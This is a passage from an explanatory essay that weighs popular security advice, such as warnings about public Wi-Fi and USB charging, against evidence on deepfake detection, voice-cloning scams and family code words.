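Following the advice also takes little effort for somebody who already carries a charger, and a few people do have well-funded enemies. Ashley Allen, a security engineer interviewed by Communications of the ACM, thinks that a government might use the technique against a particular person, but that easier ways into a phone usually exist. This justifies warning diplomats and dissidents, and updating phones, but not a notice to every airport passenger, least of all from the agency that controls what goes into the building.

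### Public Wi-Fi was once dangerous

The same TSA post told travellers not to use free public Wi-Fi, especially for purchases. This was good advice in 2010, when many websites encrypted only the login page and a free browser add-on called Firesheep let anyone in a café take over the Facebook accounts of people at the next table. Most sites now encrypt the whole visit, so someone snooping on the network can usually see which site a customer has opened, but not the password or card number.

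*Public Wi-Fi Security and the Spread of Fear, Uncertainty, and Doubt* (2026), a paper for the main conference on human-computer interaction, calls the blanket warning a "security myth". It describes public Wi-Fi as generally safe because this encryption stops nearly all common network attacks, and says commercial incentives help sustain the fear.

Public Wi-Fi still carries some risk and, unlike public chargers, has real victims. In 2024, Australian police charged a man with running fake Wi-Fi networks at airports and on flights, which sent people to a page asking for their email or social media password. A court later sent him to prison. Encryption doesn't protect a password typed into an attacker's own page. It also relies on people heeding certificate warnings. After Google redesigned Chrome's warnings, users still clicked through 28% of them, although browsers don't allow this on some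 important sites.

"Don't type your email password into a Wi-Fi login page" is defensible advice. People who follow the Better Business Bureau's advice to "Never make a purchase or log in to accounts while on public Wi-Fi" (quoted in The Hacklore Newsletter's *Hacklore, the Valentine's Day Edition*, 2026) give up much more for little extra safety.

### The letter against "hacklore"

On November 24, 2025, about a hundred security specialists published *An Open Letter* (2025) asking officials, employers and journalists to stop repeating "catchy but inaccurate advice", which they call hacklore. The specialists included former heads of the American and British national cybersecurity agencies and senior staff from Google and Microsoft. They want to retire six pieces of advice.

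| Advice to retire | The signatories' reason |
|---|---|
| Avoid public Wi-Fi | Large-scale compromises are exceedingly rare, because modern products encrypt traffic |
| Never scan QR codes | The danger lies in the scam that follows, not in the scan |
| Never charge from public USB ports | No verified cases affecting everyday users |
| Turn off Bluetooth and NFC (the short-range link for contactless payment) | Attacks are extraordinarily rare and usually need special hardware, closeness and an unpatched device |
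| Regularly clear cookies | Modern tracking also uses other methods |
| Regularly change passwords | No evidence that it reduces crime, and it often leads to weaker passwords |

The signatories instead recommend updating important devices and apps, turning on multi-factor authentication (also called two-factor authentication), and using a password manager to generate and store long, unique passphrases. They also want software makers to build products that are safe without any effort from the user.

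The letter is expert opinion and contains almost no numbers. It recommends password managers, and its signatories include the security chiefs of two companies that sell them, 1Password and Dashlane. The evidence outside the letter is strongest on changing passwords. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) studied old accounts at a university that forced regular changes, and found that for 41% of accounts, someone who knew a previous password could work out the new one within seconds.

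Even critics tend to accept the points about Wi-Fi and USB. Low Entropy's *The Hacklore Letter and Privacy* calls the letter solid advice for protecting devices but complains that it gives up on online privacy, which some of the old habits helped protect. Warnings about QR codes are also harder to dismiss than warnings about chargers, because criminals have stuck fake codes on parking meters to collect card numbers. Bob Lord, who runs the campaign, replies that the code only delivers the scam, which is technically correct but unlikely to matter to a driver who has been scammed.

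The signatories exclude people at high individual risk, and much bad advice begins as guidance meant for those people. The Hacklore Newsletter's *Holiday Travel Hacklore Update* (2026) describes a magazine article that passed on guidance from France's cybersecurity agency to ordinary readers. The agency had written the guidance for senior officials, lawyers, journalists and dissidents, among others.

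The campaign also leaves out financial scams, which it treats as a separate problem. This is a large omission for anyone worried about deepfakes, because a password manager may stop a thief from logging in to a bank account, but it can't stop the owner from sending money to a fake investment adviser.

### Why nobody can prove such advice wrong

In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Herley explained why the list of security precautions only grows. One observed failure can show that a practice is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because the failure may not have happened yet.

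To refute the claim that people must avoid public chargers to be safe, somebody would have to find a person who uses them and is safe. A traveller who has used them for ten years without trouble doesn't prove this, because the attack could come tomorrow. Similarly, Herley had used a six-letter, lower-case password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, and that doesn't refute the rule against short passwords. Experience therefore can't remove a precaution from the list, while new attacks, real or imagined, can add more.

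The rules can also become impossible to follow together. In the 2016 lecture *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, Herley considered the standard advice to use strong, random passwords and never reuse them. Someone with 100 accounts and a random 40-bit password for each would have to remember 4,000 bits, plus 524 more to know which password belongs to which account. That is equivalent to memorising 1,361 digits of pi.

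His argument applies only to claims with no time limit. Somebody could test the claim "Public chargers will infect at least one phone in 100,000 this year" and find it false. Agencies that want to warn the public could be asked for a number like this. The FBI and FCC had none when Snopes asked.

Nobody involved has much reason to look for a confirmed case. Krebs noted that his site got "a nice bump in traffic" from the 2023 tweets. Over the 2025 holidays, USA Today, Forbes and others ran the TSA's nine-month-old post again. Shops sell data-blocking cables, and The Hacklore Newsletter found that the sellers of one cable cited growing demand as a sign of "heightened awareness of data privacy". Even experts who know the record hedge. Tom Kirkham, who runs a security firm, told Communications of the ACM that there were no confirmed cases but still advised readers not to plug into public USB ports.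 He added that he didn't mind a little paranoia if it kept them away from unfamiliar sockets.

For *Who Comes Up with This Stuff?* (2023), Lorenzo Neil and colleagues interviewed 21 people who write general security advice. These writers tried to cover as much as possible and made little effort to cut or play down the less important parts. They usually revised their material only after a major security event, and they rarely tested it on its intended readers.

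Chatbots now pass on security advice as well. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) scored 18 AI models on 450 questions adapted from Reddit. The average score was 82%, but one response in ten scored below 65%, and some of those were harmful. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested.

### Too much good advice

Outright myths may be the smaller part of the problem. In *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web*, Redmiles, Warford and colleagues (2020) found 374 different pieces of advice in 1,264 documents. Spending a minute a month on each would take more than six hours a month. The researchers then had 1,586 users and 41 security professionals judge the advice.

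Users found most of the security advice reasonably clear and practical. The professionals considered 89% of it effective, but when asked which items belonged among the five most important, they named 118. Redmiles wrote in her dissertation, *Quality and Inequity in Digital Security Education*, that experts are "unable or unwilling to narrow down" what matters most.

The 89% figure is somewhat doubtful because it records opinions rather than outcomes. An expert who asks whether a measure could ever help will nearly always answer yes, a habit Herley criticised in 2009. Even so, the figure suggests that deleting the false items would still leave far too many.

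Ranking the rest requires measuring how many attacks each one stops. Google had done this for account security a year earlier. In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, Doerfler, Thomas and colleagues (2019) examined more than 350,000 real hijacking attempts in which Google had asked for extra proof of identity. Google's public summary gave the share of attacks each type of challenge blocked.

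| Extra proof of identity | Automated attacks | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the owner's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Physical security key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Questions that rely on memory did much worse, stopping as few as 10% of phishing attempts. The study also measured friction, which advisers seldom do. Among 1.2 million legitimate users, 52% failed to sign in when challenged, although 97% got into their accounts within a short time. Google asked for extra proof only when a login looked suspicious, so most logins involved no challenge. It also estimated that only one user in a million faced targeted attackers, so for nearly everyone the difference between stopping 76% and 100% of those attacks hardly matters.

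Newer figures point the same way but are harder to interpret. Microsoft researchers reported in 2023 that multi-factor authentication reduced the risk of compromise by 99.2%, and by 98.6% where the password had already leaked. They compared accounts with and without it, and people who turn it on may be more careful in other ways. Google turned on two-step verification automatically for 150 million people, and said in 2022 that compromises among them had fallen by half. A whole population can probably expect a reduction closer to half, since thieves have other ways into an account. Some now relay one-time codes through a fake login page as the victim types them. Passkeys, which the letter's signatories prefer, resist this because they work only on the genuine site.

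No comparable table exists for charging ports, because there are no attacks to count.

### Who pays for bad advice

Wasted effort is the easiest drawback to measure, and a recent experiment measured it for advice that sounds sensible. In *Am I Just Dumb?*, Van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people in the Netherlands to follow government campaign advice to change the default passwords on smart devices and check for updates. Each person tried both steps on three of six bestselling products, which included a camera, a printer and a smart plug.

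None of the six devices seems to have had the simple password, shared by every unit, that the campaigns describe. People looked for one anyway, and in 33 of the 84 password sessions they found no password setting. In 50 they found the password for their online account instead, and in 49 of those they believed they had followed the advice. People found out whether the device was up to date in fewer than half of the update sessions. A fifth of all sessions lasted ten minutes or more.

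Participants in the same experiment also blamed themselves. The researchers had told them beforehand that a setting might not apply to a device, yet nobody concluded that it didn't. They assumed they were doing something wrong, and in seven sessions a researcher had to reassure someone who was visibly upset. The sample is small, and the study involved devices in a laboratory, not scams. Still, if people feel stupid for failing to find a password that doesn't exist, a fraud victim who had heard plenty of warnings probably feels worse and may be less willing to report the loss.

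The other two harms, lost trust and the displacement of better advice, are supported mostly by argument. Vaughn (2026), a security practitioner, says that people who have heard confident nonsense about Wi-Fi won't listen when the same expert recommends multi-factor authentication, because "the credibility is already spent". This is plausible, and it fits with the idea that people have a limited effort budget. The best related evidence is the finding that harmless notifications reduce attention to security warnings, but what holds for pop-ups may not apply to leaflets. A trial could test the claim by giving one group four good tips and another the same four mixed with six useless ones, then comparing how many people in each group turn on multi-factor authentication.

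### Three claims about cloned voices

Advice about AI scams is new enough that some of it can still be corrected before it becomes entrenched. Three claims about voice cloning are often repeated, and some are much better supported than others.

**Three seconds of audio is enough to clone a voice.** This claim began with VALL-E, a system Microsoft researchers described in January 2023. It was trained on 60,000 hours of English speech and could imitate a new speaker from a three-second recording. That May, McAfee, a security company that sells protection against scams, announced that its researchers had produced an "85% voice match" from three seconds of audio. Most news stories repeated McAfee's version. The percentage came from the company's own benchmark and doesn't measure how often a parent would mistake the clone for their child.

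The claim accurately describes what the technology can do, but it is nearly useless as advice because almost everyone has spoken for three seconds in a video or to a stranger on the phone. A familiar voice therefore no longer proves who is calling.

The warning against saying "yes" to unknown callers is older than modern voice cloning. In March 2017 the FCC told consumers that callers were asking "Can you hear me?", recording the answer, and using it as a "voice signature" to authorise charges. Snopes had rated the story unproven that January. It couldn't identify any way a scammer could use a recorded "yes" to charge someone without already having the person's account details.

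Voice cloning has revived the warning against saying "yes" to unknown callers, but it makes the word less important, because a cloning program can produce it from any other speech. Someone who avoids the word but argues with the caller for a minute gives a far better sample than a "yes" lasting well under a second. Prasad and colleagues (2020) tested the related belief that answering a robocall brings more of them. In *Who's Calling?*, they monitored more than 66,000 phone lines for eleven months and found no sign that answering increased the number of calls. Hanging up on a suspicious caller is still sensible.

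The advice to delete voicemail greetings seems to come from the claim that three seconds of audio is enough to clone a voice. A scammer could use a greeting, since it is a clean recording of a voice attached to a phone number. But when the FTC warned about cloned voices in March 2023, it suggested that the clip might come from content posted online. A video there is usually longer than a greeting, and the page around it may name the speaker's relatives, whom the scammer also needs to find.

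Replacing a voicemail greeting with the phone's default message takes perhaps two minutes, once. Over ten years, that averages 12 seconds a year, more than the five seconds a year that reported losses from distress scams would justify. If victims report only 2% of their losses to the authorities, the advice would need to prevent about one distress scam in twenty to be worth the time. Nobody knows whether even that many start with a greeting. The default message also keeps legitimate callers, such as a doctor's receptionist, from confirming that they have the right number.

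## Advice to spot deepfakes by eye or ear

Even if a familiar voice no longer proves who is calling, much public advice about deepfakes encourages people to hope that they can tell by listening carefully whether a computer produced it. The advice offers similar clues for pictures and video.

The infographic *Deepfake Media Scams* (2025), from the FBI and the American Bankers Association Foundation, lists six signs of a fake: blurry or distorted features, too much or too little blinking, unreal-looking hair or teeth, sound out of sync with the picture, a flat or unnatural voice, and odd shadows or lighting. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) adds distorted hands and feet, unrealistic glasses or jewellery, and lag. It also recommends listening to the "tone and word choice" of a call from a loved one.

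Companies and consumer groups have added more signs to the list. PayPal's *How to identify deepfake videos and fraudulent investment schemes in 2026* mentions stiff head movements and a smile that doesn't reach the eyes. UBS's *Seeing is not always believing* suggests looking for extra moles, odd facial hair and glare on glasses. Which?'s *Ultra-realistic deepfakes herald the next generation of scams*, a 2026 press release from the British consumer group, warns about people who don't look at the camera, skin that is too smooth, and small details that change from moment to moment, such as the logo on a uniform.

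Many of these signs also appear in genuine video calls, where a bad connection can blur the face and delay the sound, and a desk lamp can cast odd shadows. Some could apply to almost anyone, since a face can count as suspicious for being too blurry or too perfect.

### Why the clues worked and what happened to them

Early face-swapping programs learned from photographs, which rarely show people with their eyes shut, so the faces they produced hardly blinked. Later programs learned from video. When a scammer wears a swapped face on a live call, most of the blinks are also his own, because the program copies his expressions onto the new face.

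Image generators drew extra or merged fingers because they learned what hands look like without learning how they are built. *The New Guidelines for Identifying AI Deepfakes*, a page by the American bank Synovus for its customers, says these mistakes have become less common.

The clues about lips and lighting come from altering a real recording. Someone who puts new words into a politician's mouth has to redraw the lips and leave the rest of the face alone, and someone who swaps a face has to match the light in the original room. Viewers can see when the new part matches poorly. According to the University of Queensland's *How to spot a deepfake video*, newer tools produce smoother facial movement, better lip-syncing and more realistic lighting. Some systems now generate a whole clip, picture and sound together, from a written description. Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) point out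 in *What I See is What I Hear* that a clip made this way has no untouched original for an altered part to clash with.

Flat speech was once the easiest way to spot a fake voice. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes early systems that joined recorded fragments of speech. Their speech had mechanical intonation and audible breaks between fragments. Today's systems learn rhythm and intonation from large collections of recordings. Small faults remain, such as a regional accent that slips on rare words, but untrained listeners often can't tell these voices from real ones.

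The FBI seems aware of the problem. In its 2025 report, it describes AI content as "increasingly difficult to detect", then links to the infographic for further reading.

### How well people do without help

*As good as chance*, a review that pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants, put average accuracy at spotting deepfakes at 55.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. People scored 62% on audio, 57% on video, 53% on images and 52% on text. The title is slightly too strong, because the margin of error for audio runs from 38% to 83%, which is too wide to show whether listeners were guessing. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 studies of still faces and found 56.1% accuracy, which was reliably above chance. The difference between these two results hardly matters to somebody deciding whether to trust a profile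 picture.

Averages like these mix good fakes with bad ones, so the individual experiments are more informative.

In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) played short clips in English or Mandarin to 529 people. They made the fakes with VITS, a speech generator that was no longer among the best, trained on one woman's voice in each language. People who heard one clip at a time caught 73% of the fakes, but they also called 32% of the genuine clips fake. Results were similar in both languages, and replaying a clip didn't help. When people heard the real and fake versions of the same sentence side by side, they picked out the fake 86% of the time, but someone who answers a suspicious call has no real version to compare it with.

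Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested a better generator, the commercial service ElevenLabs, which they used to clone the voices of 220 people. In one experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking. The typical listener said yes to about 80% of pairs that matched a real person with their own clone, compared with 100% of pairs of genuine clips from one person and 11% of pairs from two people with similar voices. In a second experiment, 300 listeners judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the genuine voices.

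The clips averaged about five seconds, and listeners did better on longer ones. All the voices belonged to strangers. A mother may be much better at judging her son's voice, though a scammer would also rush and worry her.

People can do much better with video. Pasternak and colleagues showed 80 people 30 clips each of American politicians and newscasters, half of them fake, and the 31 participants with normal hearing were right 88% of the time. The researchers made the fakes with free programs available in early 2025 (FaceFusion for swapping faces, SyncTalk for lip movements, and HierSpeech++ and Seed-VC for voices). They left out commercial generators because companies can change those without notice. They also discarded clips with obvious faults, so these were not the crudest fakes. But the participants knew to expect fakes, could replay each clip, and may have recognised some of the politicians.

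The other 49 participants, who were deaf or hard of hearing, scored 76%. Deaf participants without cochlear implants caught only 41% of the fakes in which just the audio was fake. Advice to listen for a flat voice is no use to them, but the checklists give everyone the same advice.

Which? surveyed 514 British adults in March 2026 and reported that 70% failed to sort three videos correctly as real or fake. The full breakdown implies that the average person got nearly two of the three right, or about 64%. If everyone had guessed, only one in eight would have sorted all three correctly, compared with the 30% who did. Which? didn't name the generators in its press release. Specialists had trouble too. A team at Kingston University used detection tools on eight fake videos and found only three conclusively fake, while another expert judged three videos to be fake that the Kingston team had identified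 as real.

### Skill and suspicion

Anyone can catch more fakes just by becoming more suspicious, so psychologists measure discrimination separately from response bias, a general tendency to give one answer. With *H* for the share of fakes that people call fake, and *F* for the share of genuine items that they call fake, the two measures are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means no ability to tell fake from genuine, and a higher d′ means better ability. A negative *c* means a lean towards answering "fake", and a positive *c* means a lean towards "genuine".

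The first row of the table shows an invented listener who calls 73% of everything fake. The d′ and *c* values for the two voice experiments are calculated from their overall results.

| Who judged | Fakes called fake (H) | Genuine called fake (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented listener | 73% | 73% | 0 | −0.61 |
| Mai and colleagues, voices | 73% | 32% | 1.07 | −0.08 |
| Barrington and colleagues, voices | 61% | 33% | 0.73 | 0.09 |
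| Pasternak and colleagues, hearing viewers | 87% | 11% | 2.35 | 0.04 |
| Pasternak and colleagues, deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers | 83% | 30% | 1.47 | −0.20 |

The invented listener can't tell fake clips from genuine ones, yet catches as many fakes as the participants in the first voice experiment. The two groups in the last two rows caught almost the same share of fakes, and their accuracy differed mostly because the deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers rejected more genuine clips.

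*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* found the opposite bias in its experiments, where listeners consistently leaned towards calling cloned voices human. This bias is more dangerous for somebody on the phone to a scammer.

Only one of these experiments used scam calls. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people judged 16 openings of calls about bank fraud, taxes, lotteries and prizes. Human speakers read half of them, and stock voices from the commercial service Play.ht read the rest. Participants' d′, which measures how well they told the two apart, was about zero. This is better evidence than their 37.5% accuracy, which the paper describes as worse than chance. "Unsure" answers counted as wrong, so 50% isn't a fair benchmark. The study was very small, and the voices didn't imitate anyone in particular.

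Participants took "um", pauses and stumbles as proof of a human speaker, but the researchers had written these into the scripts for both the human and the AI voices. Participants also took a monotone as a sign of AI, as the infographic recommends, but several of the human recordings were monotonous too. The nine participants who had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programmes averaged 6.4 correct answers out of 16, compared with 6 for the whole group.

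Even someone who could always tell an AI voice from a human one would not know from that alone which calls were scams. All 16 clips were scams, including those read by humans, so a listener who correctly recognised a human voice would have been in just as much danger. A genuine reminder from a clinic, meanwhile, may well use a synthetic voice.

### What tips and training add

Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, compared five short lessons. They randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to one of the lessons or to none, then showed each person ten fake images and five genuine ones. Some of the fakes had gone viral, and others came from generators such as DALL-E 3 and Midjourney.

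Written tips about hands, glossy skin, garbled text, shadows and implausible scenes helped people catch fakes, and adding example pictures helped more. A game, ten practice images with feedback, and a paragraph on how generators work made no reliable difference. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 600 other people, the game helped too.

The table shows how far each group differed from the group without a lesson, in percentage points of accuracy.

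| Lesson | Fakes, at once | Genuine, at once | Fakes, two weeks later | Genuine, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written tips, first trial | +7.5 | −1.0 | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Tips with pictures, first trial | +13.0 | −4.0 | +4.9 | −1.5 |
| Written tips, second trial | +11.3 | −5.6 | +6.9 | −2.7 |
| Tips with pictures, second trial | +12.6 | −0.2 | +8.6 | −3.0 |
| Game, second trial | +9.2 | −8.5 | +6.2 | +0.8 |

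In the table, all the immediate gains in spotting fakes were statistically reliable. After two weeks, only the gain from tips with pictures in the second trial was still reliable.

The results don't rule out that the tips made people more sceptical of genuine images, although the researchers conclude that they did not. Each person judged only five genuine images, and the tests could not exclude a drop of more than five points for either kind of tip. The game clearly reduced accuracy on genuine images in the second trial. In the first trial, the group averages imply that tips with pictures raised d′, which measures the ability to tell fake images from genuine ones, only from 1.28 to 1.49. Meanwhile *c*, which measures the tendency to call images genuine, fell from 0.35 to 0.09. Much of the 13-point gain therefore seems to have come from calling more images fake. In the second trial d′ rose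 from 1.45 to 1.84, so skill accounted for more of the gain.

Other trials of tips have had the same side effect. Guo and colleagues tested general media literacy tips against tips specific to AI images, using news headlines paired with pictures. According to Geissler and colleagues, the specific tips helped more against fakes but made people less accurate on genuine images. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, repeated lessons on flaws in artificial faces made people more inclined to call faces fake, probably because the lessons included no genuine ones. Genuine examples should be easy to add, both to lessons and to public checklists, which rarely show what a genuine but badly lit video looks like.

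Training people to detect fakes by ear has achieved less. Mai and colleagues let half of their participants hear five labelled fakes beforehand, which raised confidence-weighted accuracy by 3.8 percentage points. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) played 30 young Mandarin speakers about 12 minutes of stories labelled "human" or "AI". The AI voices were clones made with GPT-SoVITS, a free program. Listeners were poor at telling the voices apart before the training and only minimally better afterwards, although scalp electrodes now picked up different brain responses to the two kinds of speech. The researchers hope that better training could teach people to use this difference. Neither experiment tested whether the effect lasted beyond the session.

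Reviews also find limited gains. *As good as chance* found that accuracy averaged 65% in experiments that tried to improve it, but some of those experiments gave people help from AI detectors or exaggerated the flaws in the fakes, which a leaflet cannot do. For still faces, Stockner and colleagues found that accuracy in such experiments averaged 62%. Somoray, Miller and Holmes, in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, reviewed studies published up to the end of 2023 and called the results of such interventions mixed.

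Lessons about flaws also go out of date. The generators named in these experiments had all appeared by 2025, and a tip to look for merged fingers becomes less useful with each new release.

### Warnings that make people doubt genuine videos

In two online experiments with political videos, published in 2022, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow tested the effect of warning people that deepfakes exist without telling them how to recognise one. People who read a warning were no better at spotting manipulated videos, and they were more likely to think that whatever they watched was fake, even when it was genuine.

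Mai and colleagues describe a study by Köbis and others in which neither telling people about the harm deepfakes do nor paying them for correct answers improved detection. In a study of faces by Bray and others, examples and hints helped people catch fakes but also led them to reject more genuine photographs. Mai and colleagues suspect that their own briefing had a similar effect, since their participants rejected nearly a third of the genuine clips.

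These experiments were short, and none shows that a single warning makes anyone distrustful for months, but the public hears warnings about deepfakes repeatedly. Doubt about genuine recordings also benefits people who are caught on one and call it fake. Pasternak and colleagues mention this advantage, known as the "liar's dividend". The same doubt could lead a customer to hang up on their bank's real fraud department.

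### One fake in a thousand

In most of these tests, at least half the items were fake. The proportion is different in real life, so suppose that one video in a thousand is fake, and that people judge videos as accurately as Geissler and colleagues' participants judged images. The table shows the expected results for 100,000 videos, 100 of them fake. The last row instead uses the accuracy of the hearing viewers in Pasternak and colleagues' experiment, who did best despite having no training.

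| Viewer | Fakes caught | Genuine videos suspected | Suspicions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson, first trial | 61 | 16,014 | 1 in 262 |
| Tips with pictures, first trial | 74 | 19,990 | 1 in 270 |
| No lesson, second trial | 68 | 16,663 | 1 in 244 |
| Tips with pictures, second trial | 81 | 16,873 | 1 in 209 |
| Hearing viewers | 87 | 11,189 | 1 in 129 |

Going by the first trial, the lesson would help a viewer catch 13 more fakes but also lead her to suspect almost 4,000 more genuine videos. When she called a video fake, she would be right no more often than before. For even half of her suspicions to be right, she could wrongly suspect only about one in 1,300 genuine videos, and nobody in these experiments came close to that.

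The calculation assumes that people would judge just as well if fakes were rare. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments with 2,215 participants and found that the share of fakes had no significant effect on how well people told real from fake. But researchers can hardly test a rate of one fake in a thousand in a laboratory, because most participants would never see a fake. At that rate, viewers would probably get bored and stop looking for fakes.

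Someone who examines videos for 30 seconds a day spends three hours a year on it. Even if this habit prevented every loss from AI-related fraud, reported losses would justify only 14 minutes a year at the lower wage. Correcting for unreported losses raises that to at most 3.4 hours.

### Crude fakes and clues from context

Defenders of the checklists can reply that scammers don't always use the best tools. Which? says bad lip-syncing, robotic voices and blurry details still turn up in some videos. Pasternak and colleagues used a face-swapping model that also runs inside Haotian AI, a program whose makers market it for fraud on live video calls. Viewers of all kinds caught 89% of the clips with swapped faces. Someone who notices a sliding jawline on a video call from an investment adviser should hang up.

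This is a good reason to act on an obvious flaw, but a weaker reason to teach people to search for subtle ones. The viewers who caught those face swaps had received no checklist, so nobody knows how much one would have helped. Searching and finding nothing can also do harm, because a person who has checked the blinking and the shadows may invest with more confidence than one who never looked. Suppose half of all videos of celebrities recommending an investment are fake. Viewers who had learned from tips with pictures, and who were as accurate as those in the first trial, would accept about a quarter of the fakes as real, and 24% of the videos they accepted would be fake.

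In that example, the subject of the video raised the chance of a fake from one in a thousand to one in two before anyone examined a face. The infographic also lists clues of this kind: pressure through fear or urgency, unexpected requests for money or secrecy, and messages that are out of character for the sender. Friends Against Scams, a British campaign, says that when a caller wants money moved, the request "is itself the scam". This clue stays just as useful as generators improve, and it works equally well against a human impostor.

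Context clues will probably stay useful longer than visual ones, but they can also mislead. Some participants in Bhatti and colleagues' study judged a call to be AI-generated, whatever it sounded like, because they reasoned that banks use automated systems. Real emergencies also come without warning and frighten people, and a grandson who really has been arrested will sound unlike himself. An urgent request for money is therefore a reason to check through another channel, such as a number the family already has, but it doesn't prove that the caller is a fraud.

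## Family code words and calling back

People can check who is calling without judging the voice. Relatives can agree in advance on a code word that anyone who phones in trouble and asks for money has to say. The person who answers can also hang up and dial a number they already have for the supposed caller.

Code words and calling back should keep working however good the fakes become. A scammer can clone a grandson's voice from a video but can't get the code word from it if he has only said the word in private with his grandmother. Calling back works because her call goes to the grandson's own phone. Scammers can make a false number appear on her screen (spoofing), but this doesn't divert her calls to the real number. To get past these checks, a scammer has to learn the word or take over the phone or account, and has to do this separately for each family.

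### How the advice spread

Some families had code words before any agency recommended them. In 2023, The Spokesman-Review's *Should you have a family ‘safe word’ against AI voice-spoofing scams?* described Dan Woods, a digital security executive who had rehearsed one with his daughters and admitted to being "a little over the top" about safety.

The British bank Starling began promoting "safe phrases" in September 2024, in a campaign that had the government's support and used a clone of the actor James Nesbitt's voice. That December, the FBI listed a secret family word first among its tips on AI fraud. It also advised hanging up and calling back, but as a way to verify calls from banks and other organisations, not from relatives. The FBI gave no evidence that either measure works.

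By 2026, advice to use a code word was widespread. The Australian bank Westpac recommended one to its customers in *The next scam won’t look like a scam* (2026), and WeLiveSecurity's *Safe word*, from the security company ESET, called it one of the "simplest but most effective" precautions. Police in Taiwan and in Japan's Shizuoka prefecture also recommend one, according to *Fixed family code words and shared rotating codes* (2026).

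The figures behind these campaigns are weak. Starling Bank's *AI voice cloning scams could catch millions out* (2024) reported a survey of 3,010 British adults, in which 28% thought a voice-cloning scammer had targeted them in the past year. Few people can reliably recognise a cloned voice, so the 28% probably reflects people's worry as well as actual scams. The survey also found that 46% didn't know such scams existed. The bank's campaign page, *Safe Phrases*, repeats the 28% figure but also states that voice cloning "isn't an issue our customers have reported".

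### Little evidence of what people do

BNZ, a New Zealand bank, surveyed 1,070 people in September 2025 and found that 7% had set up a code word with family or friends (Scoop, *AI Scam Fears Drive Shift In New Zealanders’ Online Behaviour*).

There seem to be no published figures on how many families still remember their code word a year later, or how many people ask for it during a frightening call. No published trial appears to have measured how much money code words or calling back saves, so the case for both rests on the reasoning above and on anecdotes.

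Researchers could test family code words in a trial. StaySafeOnline, an American awareness campaign, already offers a simulated conversation in which an AI voice may cry or yell. The researchers could randomly assign half of a group of consenting families to agree on a code word, then call all the families months later with a relative's cloned voice. They would also need some real relatives to make urgent calls, to find out how many genuine callers the families turn away.

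The most detailed research so far is *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues, 2025), a study of six focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94 who lived in one independent living facility in the northeastern United States. Many said they had agreed on code words with relatives, and many said they phoned family members to check suspicious messages, but the paper gives no numbers for either. Because these are self-reports from a single facility, they don't show how common the habits are or whether they prevent losses.

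One woman stopped a scammer without using a code word. The caller claimed to be her grandson and acted surprised that she didn't know his name. She said she had three grandsons and asked which one he was, and he hung up.

Some families had a blunter rule of ignoring unknown callers altogether. One participant constantly followed a grandson's advice that "if it's that important, they'll leave a message". Participants said this helped them avoid scams but also made them miss important information, including time-sensitive medical notifications. Missing one of those could easily do more harm than the average scam call. Calling back avoids most of this problem because the person still answers the phone, and hangs up to call back only if the caller asks for money or private information.

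Participants considered code words and family questions strong protection, but LaRubbio and colleagues note that people have to suspect a call before they think of asking for the word. This is a serious weakness because Barrington and colleagues found that listeners usually mistook a cloned voice for the real person's. Families could instead agree to ask for the word whenever a caller requests money, however normal the caller sounds.

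### What a code word costs

Suppose a family spends ten minutes choosing a code word and explaining how to use it, then one minute twice a year making sure everyone remembers it. Over five years, that averages four minutes a year per person. If time is worth $14.50 an hour, reported losses from distress scams justify only about five seconds a year per adult, so the code word takes about fifty times too long even if it prevents all of those losses.

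True losses are higher than reported losses, so the table shows the break-even time if losses are 10 or 100 times those reported. Not every family needs to take part, so the last two columns assume that only 90 million adults do (roughly 60 million Americans over 65, plus one younger relative for every two of them) and that all the losses fall on these families.

| True losses | All adults, $14.50 an hour | All adults, $37 an hour | Families with older relatives, $14.50 | Families with older relatives, $37 |
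|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 5 seconds | 2 seconds | 14 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 10 times as high | 46 seconds | 18 seconds | 2.3 minutes | 54 seconds |
| 100 times as high | 7.7 minutes | 3 minutes | 23 minutes | 9 minutes |

If the code word takes four minutes a year, it can break even only in the bottom row. If every adult took part, it would have to prevent just over half of the losses to break even at the lower wage, and it could not break even at the higher wage. If only families with older relatives took part, it would have to prevent 17% of the losses at the lower wage or 44% at the higher one.

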